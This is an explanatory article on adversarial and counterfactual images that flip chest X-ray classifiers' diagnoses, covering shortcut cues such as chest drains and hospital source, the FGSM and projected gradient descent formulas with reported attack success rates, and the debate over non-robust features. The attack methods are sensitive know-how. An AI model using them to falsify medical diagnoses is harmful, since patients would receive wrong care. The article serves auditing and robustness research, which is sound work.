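# Altered medical images that flip a classifier's diagnosis, and what they show about the patterns it learned

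## How a chest X-ray classifier reaches a diagnosis, and what it means to flip it

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes in a radiograph and gives a score for each of several diagnoses. It learns to do this from many thousands of labelled examples, without a written description of what pneumonia or a collapsed lung looks like. Researchers can change the network's diagnosis by altering the image, and the altered images help them find out which patterns the diagnosis depends on. The pattern may be the disease itself or something that accompanied it in the training images, such as a letter on the film, a tube in the chest or the position of the patient. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from an accuracy score if the test images come from the same source as the training images.

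### From pixels to a yes or no

The network receives a radiograph as a grid of brightness values, usually much coarser than the image a radiologist looks at. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, shrank their images to 224 by 224 pixels and suspected that the loss of detail makes networks rely more on cues other than the disease. The grid then passes through a sequence of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. According to DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, early layers tend to detect edges and later ones shapes and combinations of shapes, though a network may have millions of nodes, many of which are hard to describe in human terms.

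*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes the last steps of classification. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, a final layer turns that list into one raw score per finding, and the sigmoid function converts each raw score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Because each finding has its own score, one image can be positive for several findings at once, as real patients often are.

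The raw score is the logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds when p is the predicted probability. The sigmoid function converts the logit to the probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

| Logit | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 to 1 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| +4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 2. The logit is therefore the better scale for measuring how much an alteration changed a prediction.

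A classifier's score becomes a diagnosis only when someone picks a threshold above which it counts as positive. Zech and colleagues had a screening tool in mind, so they set theirs low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, which also produced many false alarms. A threshold that works in one hospital can fail badly in another. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tuned thresholds on one public dataset and applied them unchanged to three others. On those datasets, several models still caught over 90% of true cases but wrongly flagged almost all the patients without the disease.

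A diagnosis flips when the score crosses the threshold, so the change needed depends on the original score. If the threshold is 12%, or a logit of −2, an image that scores −2.1 flips after an increase of 0.2. An image at −6 can rise by 3.5, which multiplies the odds by about 30, and still be negative, so counting only flips in an audit will miss the larger effect.

### Labels and the measure of success

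Training needs a label for every image, and radiologists do not have time to label hundreds of thousands by hand. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, gathered 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital and used software to extract labels from the reports radiologists had already written. The software searches each report's summary for mentions of 14 observations, uses rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. In their worked example, the words "no focal consolidation" produce a negative label for consolidation, a pattern that might fit an infection produces an uncertain label for pneumonia, and old rib fractures produce a positive label for fracture. Patients often have several findings at once. About 56% of the studies show a support device such as a tube or pacemaker, 40%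 a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and 9% a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, commonly called a collapsed lung).

Many of these labels are wrong. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to judge 120 CheXpert images, and each agreed with only about half of the labels. For pneumothorax, they agreed with 20% and 40%. Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports for the 70 images where at least one radiologist had objected to the label. The report supported the objection in 64 cases, so the labeling software seems to have caused most of the errors. The sample is small, but a larger study also found problems. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the same 650 studies twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. Of the findings marked positive from the images, 59% were marked negative from the reports, and 40% of those marked positive from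 the reports were marked negative from the images.

People did the labelling, so software errors cannot explain that disagreement. A radiologist who writes a report knows why the patient came in, unlike someone who sees only the image. A classifier trained on report labels therefore learns, in part, to predict what a well-informed radiologist would write, and any visible trace of the patient's circumstances helps it do so. For this reason, some researchers check their results on images with better labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax pixel by pixel.

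The usual measure of a classifier's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC needs no threshold, and it does not change just because a disease is more common in one collection of images than in another. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show why one image scored higher than another or whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple read-outs on MedCLIP, a model that had learned from radiographs and medical text. They reached an AUC of 0.839 for pneumothorax, yet the model was overconfident, and its probabilities did not match how often the disease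 was present. An output of 88% therefore may not match a patient's actual risk.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Researchers usually split the test set off at random from the same pool as the training set, so it contains the same coincidence and cannot reveal the shortcut.

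An early example of a misleading cue in chest radiography was the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images were positive, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It was lower within each original source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled figure could be higher than both because the two sources had such different rates of pneumonia that any method of telling them apart would raise the score. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

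A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show the patient's left or right, was an especially strong clue, but the network didn't need it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. This does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used such clues, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.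 These results, obtained without editing any images, are strong evidence that the classifier relied on clues to the hospital.

Sources of this kind are easy to overlook. At Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency-department scans from ward scans without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and that the hospital stored images from those scanners with light and dark reversed.

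Projection view is another cue. For patients who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front; for those too ill to leave their beds, it passes from front to back, often from a portable machine. The view is therefore related to how sick the patient is. It also changes the picture, because in a front-to-back image the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *CARE-X* (2026) uses separate thresholds for the two views when judging whether a heart is enlarged. A classifier should account for view when measuring a heart, but should not treat it as a symptom. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) deliberately creates the worst case, with a training set in which every enlarged heart was imaged front to back and every normal one back to front, and a test set with the opposite pairings. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) covers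 ten strengths of a similar link between view and effusion. There is evidence that the cue matters in practice too. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a pneumonia classifier trained to be less sensitive to view did better at outside hospitals.

The most troubling shortcuts are medical devices, since doctors put them there because of the disease. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest after a pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes found that the pneumothoraces it missed were very often those without a drain. On the test set, its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with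 a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four in five of the pneumothoraces had a drain. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the classifier did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same kind of drop on both CheXpert and the NIH images when the test leaves out images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap does not show that the problem has shrunk, because their drain group also contained thousands of images with a drain but no pneumothorax, and a drain cannot help a classifier rank images that all have one. Some of their drain labels were also wrong. Researchers still use drains as a test case. One experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used 576 radiographs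 with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, chosen so that the drain predicted the label perfectly.

A classifier can also use patient traits as cues. Networks can estimate age, sex and body size from a radiograph, as Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *RoentMod*, and an enlarged heart is more common in older people. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) studies sex as a cue for pleural effusion. However, an apparent effect of one cue may come from another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in pneumothorax performance between men and women, which was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains.

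The last source is other disease. Cooke and colleagues used an image generator to add a single condition to radiographs without findings, then checked the scores for all the other conditions. Those scores changed in every model they tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. The generator often enlarged the heart too, which could justify some of the changes, but an enlarged heart doesn't suggest a hernia. Sick people tend to have several conditions at once, so a classifier can do well on average by scoring general sickness.

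### What altered images add

Like any comparison of patient groups, the drain result has a weakness, because patients with drains differ from patients without them in other ways too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention that the drain cases were more numerous and had better labels, and the collapsed lung may also look different after treatment. Isolating the drain's effect would require two images of the same patient on the same day, one with the drain and one without. Hospitals can't supply such a pair, but editing an X-ray can produce one.

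Before editing images, many researchers use a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Some methods compute how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel; others blank out or blur parts of the image and measure how much the score falls. Both show which areas influenced the score, but not which features in those areas the network responded to. If the map has a bright patch at the edge of the lung, the network could have responded to the rim of escaped air or to the drain that runs across it.

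Altered images come in two main kinds. An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change, computed from the classifier, that alters the prediction and is usually too faint to see. It shows that the score can change without any visible change in the anatomy, but looking at the altered image reveals little about why. A counterfactual image is a real image altered to show what would have to differ for the prediction to differ, such as the same chest with a larger heart or without the marker. Researchers make counterfactuals by hand or with a generator, a separate trained model that produces or edits images. DeGrave used them on COVID-19 detectors, among other systems.

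When an edited image flips a diagnosis, an auditor has to check whether the added disease or some other change caused the flip. In an invented example, a chest X-ray without a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) gets a logit of −2, a 12% probability of pneumothorax. An edited version with a collapsed lung gets +2, or 88%, and the classifier appears to have responded to the collapse. But suppose the generator that made the edit learned from images in which collapsed lungs mostly came with drains, so it drew a thin tube as well. The auditor then needs two more images, one with only the tube and one with only the collapse. If the tube alone gives a logit of +1.5 and the collapse alone gives −1.5, the classifier is mostly detecting tubes, and a patient whose collapsed lung has not yet been drained would get a probability of only 18%.

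## Computing the smallest pixel change that flips a diagnosis

An adversarial perturbation usually flips a classifier's diagnosis without making a visible change that a radiologist could name, such as adding a tube or a collapsed lung. An auditor can compute the smallest such perturbation to measure how close an image is to receiving a different diagnosis.

### Stating the problem

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), z(x) its logit and t the decision threshold. If the classifier calls the image negative, the task is to find the smallest change η for which

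z(x + η) ≥ t,

with every pixel still between 0 and 1. If the classifier calls the image positive, the logit has to fall below t instead. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, state the problem in much the same form for a network that looks for faint inserts in CT scans of a plastic test object. They note that many applications add a condition: a person should read the image the same way before and after. Without it, painting in a realistic pneumothorax would also count as a solution.

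The smallest change that flips a diagnosis depends on the norm, which is the rule the researcher chooses for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 2/255 under this norm lets every pixel change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary 8-bit image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

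A change that is smaller under one norm can be larger under the other, and neither norm measures medical importance. Slightly brightening a whole chest X-ray means nothing clinically, yet it gives a larger L2 distance than adding a thin line near the edge of the lung, which may be a sign of a pneumothorax.

Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, so researchers usually set a limit, ε, on the size of the change and search within it for the change that shifts the prediction most. If this flips the prediction, the smallest change is at most ε, but if it doesn't, a better search might still find a flip within the limit. The Carlini–Wagner method, which Balli and colleagues also used, searches for the minimum more directly by minimising the squared L2 size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the prediction has flipped. On their CT images, it succeeded in close to half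 of cases.

### One step or many

Most methods start from the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the network's error would grow if that pixel became brighter. Training already relies on a similar calculation, and one backward pass through the network produces it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used it for the fast gradient sign method:

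η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error (the training loss), θ represents the network's weights and y is the correct label. The method uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε. This suits the L-infinity norm, which is the same whether one pixel changes by ε or all of them do. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes an L2 version, which divides the gradient by its length, so pixels with more influence on the error change more.

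A gradient describes the network only near the image where someone computed it. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The Clip operation limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε, and the search usually starts from a random point within that limit. The method comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also trained networks on the altered images to make their predictions harder to flip.

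### Why faint changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a small budget can be enough to flip a diagnosis. Its logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so changing the image by η changes the logit by w · η, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out this argument, which goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues.

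Suppose a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, has a logit of −2, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing a pixel by 2/255, or about 0.0078, then shifts the logit up or down by about 0.000078. If every pixel with a positive weight becomes brighter by that amount and every pixel with a negative weight becomes darker, the logit rises by about 3.9, from −2 to 1.9. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel.

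| Change to the image | L-infinity size | L2 size | Shift in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 12% |
| Every pixel by 2/255, random directions | 0.008 | 1.76 | about 0.018, up or down | 12% |
| Every pixel by 2/255, directions matched to the weights | 0.008 | 1.76 | 3.9 | 87% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from the number of pixels. The total of n equal shifts grows in proportion to n when they all point the same way, but the typical total grows only with the square root of n when they point at random. The matched pattern is therefore √n times as effective, here 224 times, whatever the size of the weights. It lifts this image to 50% with just over 1/255 per pixel. For random noise to do the same, it would have to land more than 110 standard deviations from its average, which never happens in practice.

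Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the argument to carry over, and the success of their one-step method made the idea popular. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing how a network's output changes along a line from the original image to the altered one. If the explanation were right, the output would change at a constant rate between the two images. Instead, its slope changed along the way, and more often in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The weighted-sum example therefore explains how tiny changes can accumulate, but it cannot predict how far a real logit will move, so an auditor has to measure that.

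### Results on chest X-rays

*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) reports an early test of ten ways to alter an image. The team trained two networks on the NIH images to separate "disease" from "no finding", then altered 200 test images, 93 with disease and 107 without. Before the alterations, the networks were only 70% and 73% accurate. All five gradient-based methods reduced accuracy to 0 or 1%. Blurring reduced it to about 5% and random noise to about 30%, but people could easily see most of those alterations.

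Changing a single pixel never worked. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that one grey pixel has less scope to mislead a network than one colour pixel. A simpler explanation, based on the linear example, is that one pixel among tens of thousands contributes very little to the total.

In the same year, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues tested projected gradient descent on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, and returned to the subject in *Science* in 2019. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method flipped every prediction in the pneumothorax test, which used one network and a yes-or-no label.

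Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, compared one-step and repeated attacks on CheXpert, using six labels and four networks. The one-step method reduced the AUC of one network, DenseNet121, from 0.878 to 0.298, and the repeated method reduced it to 0.027. An AUC that close to zero means the network ranked nearly every positive image below the negative ones. The AUCs of the other three networks fell to between 0.20 and 0.34 after one step and to between 0.04 and 0.09 after many. Perturbations computed on one network often lowered the AUC of another. Those made with DenseNet121 cut the AUC of VGG16 from 0.884 to 0.335. The experiment compares the two methods fairly but provides little evidence about invisible changes, because the budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost a third of the way from black to white.

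More recent work allowed much smaller pixel changes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network on each of three collections: children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans, and photographs of the retina. They altered only images that the networks had classified correctly, with changes of 0.1% to 1% of the pixel range. Projected gradient descent and a close variant flipped the diagnosis for 93 to 100% of the images, and the one-step method did so for 71%.

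They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the pixel range. The noise barely changed the predictions on unaltered images, although it was at least three times as strong as the computed perturbations. The linear example predicts this difference between matched and random patterns. But on altered images, the same noise nearly always pushed the prediction back towards the original class. In a weighted sum, noise would move the logit further from the original class about as often as back towards it. The result fits the finding that a network's output curves sharply in the directions these methods find.

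Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested a DenseNet121 that sorted X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. A one-step change of 2.1% per pixel reduced its accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. Because scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of similar size, Gabriel and Yusuf infer that hospital systems may already be at risk. That does not follow, since the direction of a change matters much more than its size. To have the same effect, an ordinary artefact would have to line up with the patterns the network responds to, and Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that larger random changes did little.

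### Creating a diagnosis and removing one

In the linear example, a given budget can move the logit equally far up or down, but the threshold can still make the diagnosis easier to flip in one direction. With a screening threshold of −2, a negative image with a logit of −3 has to rise by 1, while a positive image with a logit of +3 has to fall by 5. A budget of 2/255 can move the logit by 3.9, which is enough to flip the negative image but not the positive one. A low threshold therefore makes false alarms easier to produce than missed cases.

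There is little evidence on whether disease is easier to add than to remove when the classifier is a real network. In Gabriel and Yusuf's test, accuracy fell by 36 percentage points on normal images, 28 on COVID-19 and 20 on other pneumonia. The network called 24 of the 50 altered normal images "other pneumonia". It also gave that label to 13 of the 50 altered COVID-19 images and classified 36 correctly, so it called at most one normal. These results are consistent with disease being easier to add, but with 50 images per class, the largest and smallest drops differ by only eight images. The method also pushed each image away from its correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one, and for COVID-19 images the nearest wrong label may simply have been another lung infection.

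A handful of published examples suggest the opposite. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows five radiographs altered by several methods. The one-step method erased the finding from both diseased images but created none in the three normal images, while projected gradient descent flipped all five. Five images are too few to settle the question, and a proper test would measure the smallest successful change separately for each direction and record the starting logits.

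### Why success rates are hard to compare

Ghamizi and colleagues doubted that near-total success in a yes-or-no test is good evidence about classifiers that score many diseases. Each of the 16 peer-reviewed chest X-ray studies they reviewed used only one image collection, and nine tested only one type of network. Their own study covered three collections, seven networks and 18 diseases. They measured the share of an image's top true labels that stayed among the network's top predictions after alteration, counting either the top one or the top three. Their main test used projected gradient descent with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255.

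The score depended heavily on the training data. On NIH images, a DenseNet121 trained on NIH data kept the top label 13.8% of the time, and one trained on CheXpert kept it 1.6% of the time. The score also depended on the test images. The NIH-trained network scored 34.4% on images from CheXpert and 3.3% on images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. DenseNet121 was harder to flip than ResNet50 on NIH images (4.8% against 3.3%) but easier to flip on PadChest (8.6% against 11.4%). The ranking of networks changed with the measure. The NIH-trained network kept the top label most often, but the PadChest-trained network kept more of the top three labels (34.9% against 21.4%).

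The result also depended on the target disease. When Ghamizi and colleagues aimed the perturbation at diseases that rarely occur alongside the patient's own, the NIH-trained network's score fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. An auditor who reports only one success rate for a classifier therefore omits most of the factors that determined it.

Some published results suggest that the search was too weak. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with a larger budget. Yet in Ghamizi and colleagues' tests, the top-label score rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, and they suspected that 25 steps were too few to explore the larger space. Gabriel and Yusuf's network was slightly more accurate at a budget of 4.3% than at 2.1%, probably because a single large step overshoots.

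Success rates can also be high because the network was wrong from the start. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested 3,500 combinations of networks, methods, budgets and image collections, including CheXpert. Their networks had learned from everyday photographs and were not retrained on medical images. The success rate hardly moved as the budget grew 16-fold, staying between 93.1% and 94.1% for one family of networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that success has little to do with the size of the change. But a network that was never trained to diagnose has no diagnosis to flip, so a count of its wrong answers after the alteration will be high at any budget. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska avoided this problem by testing only images that the network first classified correctly.

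### Alterations made through reports and diffusion models

Some newer methods remove the limit on how much each pixel can change and use a generator to produce the altered image. The changes can then look like anatomy or texture, which pixel noise rarely does, but these methods are not designed to make the changes easy to interpret.

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) start from the radiologist's report. Their software turns the report into a checklist of 17 findings, alters the checklist, and rewrites the report to match by removing and inserting sentences. A text-to-image generator then draws a new radiograph from the rewritten text. Some edits swap one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, such as a mention of fluid for a mention of the curved upper edge that fluid forms. Others add a finding from a second disease. They made 14,360 altered images from 3,590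 test images and tested seven networks on them. The networks failed on 47.3% of the edits within a disease and 88.2% of those that added a second one.

The second figure is less striking than it looks, because a network passed only if it gave its two highest scores, out of six classes, to the original class and the added one. Random guessing would fail that test 93% of the time. Also, more than half of these images came from healthy patients' reports, so a network that detected only the added pneumonia and ranked "healthy" low was marked wrong.

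The generator draws a new chest radiograph from text instead of editing the patient's own. The networks' average AUCs were between 0.65 and 0.85 on the real radiographs and between 0.52 and 0.55 on the generated ones. Part of that drop may come from how the generator draws radiographs rather than from the altered findings. Running the unaltered reports through the same generator would separate the two effects.

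Pal and colleagues stay closer to the original image. They use a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images. The model compresses the radiograph into a latent representation, a short numerical description from which it can rebuild the image. It adds noise to this description, removes the noise under the guidance of a text prompt, and rebuilds the image. The prompt contains one invented word with no fixed meaning. The researchers use the classifier's gradient to adjust how the text encoder represents the prompt until the classifier gives the rebuilt image a different diagnosis. They leave the image generator and the classifier unchanged.

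For atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue, this reduced DenseNet's AUC from 0.793 to 0.389. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.453. The rebuilt images also resembled the originals more closely, with a structural similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.81 (1 means identical). But the pixel methods may have been weaker than they could be. Projected gradient descent reduced one network's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, even though it left visible patterns on the images. Rao and colleagues had used the same method to reduce the AUC of all four of their networks to below 0.1.

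Pal and colleagues also asked a clinician to read the altered images. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with many diseases. In the remaining quarter of the many-disease images, the alteration may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a classifier that changed its answer may have been correct. Rebuilding each radiograph with an ordinary prompt, without using the classifier to guide the changes, would show how much of the shift in score comes from compression and redrawing alone.

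## What an invisible pixel pattern says about the features a network learned

A faint pixel pattern that flips a diagnosis is weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut, because such patterns can work for several reasons. The pattern may imitate a real sign of disease that people cannot see, or a trace left by the hospital's scanner. It may also exploit a quirk of one network that corresponds to nothing in the training images. Most research that tries to distinguish these explanations uses everyday photographs, and only some of it applies to X-rays.

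### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these patterns are real features of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If the label y is +1 with disease and −1 without, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that higher numbers tend to go with disease. A robust feature stays useful even after the worst small change δ to every image:

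average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unaltered images, but small changes to an image can reverse the feature's link with the label. Suppose a classifier could measure the opacity of the lung in a radiograph and the fineness of its texture.

| | Lung opacity | Fine texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average with disease | +1 | +0.1 |
| Average without disease | −1 | −0.1 |
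| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | 0.032 |
| Correct diagnoses from the sign alone | 84% | 99.9% |
| The same, after a shift of 0.2 towards the wrong answer | 79% | 0.1% |

Texture predicts the diagnosis much better than the feature a radiologist can see, until someone perturbs the image. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not push a network to rely on the visible feature.

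To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class, computed a small perturbation that made a trained network choose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

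When the targets were random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target depended on the true class, so that every cat was labeled a deer, for example. A network that learned what cats look like from these images would call cats deer and fail the test. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

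This would also explain why a perturbation computed on one chest X-ray network often works on another, as Rao and colleagues found, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar faint features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs were the ones whose classifications were easiest to flip with perturbations computed on the original network.

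### Features, leaks and bugs

Perturbing a cat towards "ship" may also make it look slightly more like a ship, in ways a person could recognise if the change were larger. A network could learn something from even that trace when the labels are random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect using just ten features from a robust linear classifier. These features were enough for 23.5% accuracy on the random-label images, but only 6.8% on the fixed-label images, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the stricter, fixed-label experiment, but the accuracy reported for the random-label experiment is probably too high.

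In another reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced perturbations that contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that flipped one network's answer while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, stayed correct. These changes flipped the first network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Changes made with ordinary projected gradient descent flipped the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with the new perturbations, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial perturbations use real features.

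Nakkiran also showed that wrong labels can make a network fragile. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its classification. Chest X-ray collections also have many wrong labels, so memorised errors may explain some of the fragility of classifiers trained on them, but this toy example cannot show how much.

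Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two kinds of perturbation are. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. They then divided this change by the typical difference in predictions between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 suggests the perturbation changed a feature all the copies had learned, while a result near 0 suggests it exploited a quirk of the first network, which they call an adversarial bug.

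With a cut-off of 0.1, bugs made up 64% of successful flips at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and almost none at 8/255. An auditor who looks for the smallest change that flips a diagnosis is therefore especially likely to find a bug. The exact budgets will differ for X-rays, which have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Bugs are also unstable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured perturbed images, 86% of those built to affect only one network returned to their original class, compared with 5% of ordinary perturbed images. Similarly, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that adding random noise to perturbed medical images nearly always pushed the prediction back towards the original class. Many of their perturbations may have been bugs, though only a test on retrained networks could confirm it.

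*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. A perturbation could then change a diagnosis by slightly shifting many unrelated features that overlap with the relevant one, which would explain why it looks like noise. The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), researchers built artificial data with known robust and non-robust features and found that training on perturbed images removed exactly the non-robust ones, leaving fewer features to overlap. Researchers still have no agreed explanation of adversarial perturbations.

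### Invisible features in medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical collections, with a budget of 4/255. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, a network trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%. On microscope images of tissue it reached 59.2%, where guessing gives 11%.

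These results make it likely that medical images contain useful patterns too faint to see. But Mouton and colleagues picked the targets at random, so part of the accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh described. They also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail a radiologist relies on and most of the fine textures a classifier trained on full-size images might use.

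A non-robust feature can also be a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an NIH image. If it did so from a faint texture left by the scanner or by image processing, that texture would also predict pneumonia wherever one hospital has more cases. It would pass the relabelling test, which shows only that a pattern predicts the label in images from the same source. Mouton and colleagues found that the pneumonia network trained on relabelled images still did well on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, but they did not test it on images from another hospital. Their results therefore don't show whether the network learned the texture of diseased lungs or that of a particular scanner.

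### Whether a perturbation counts as an explanation

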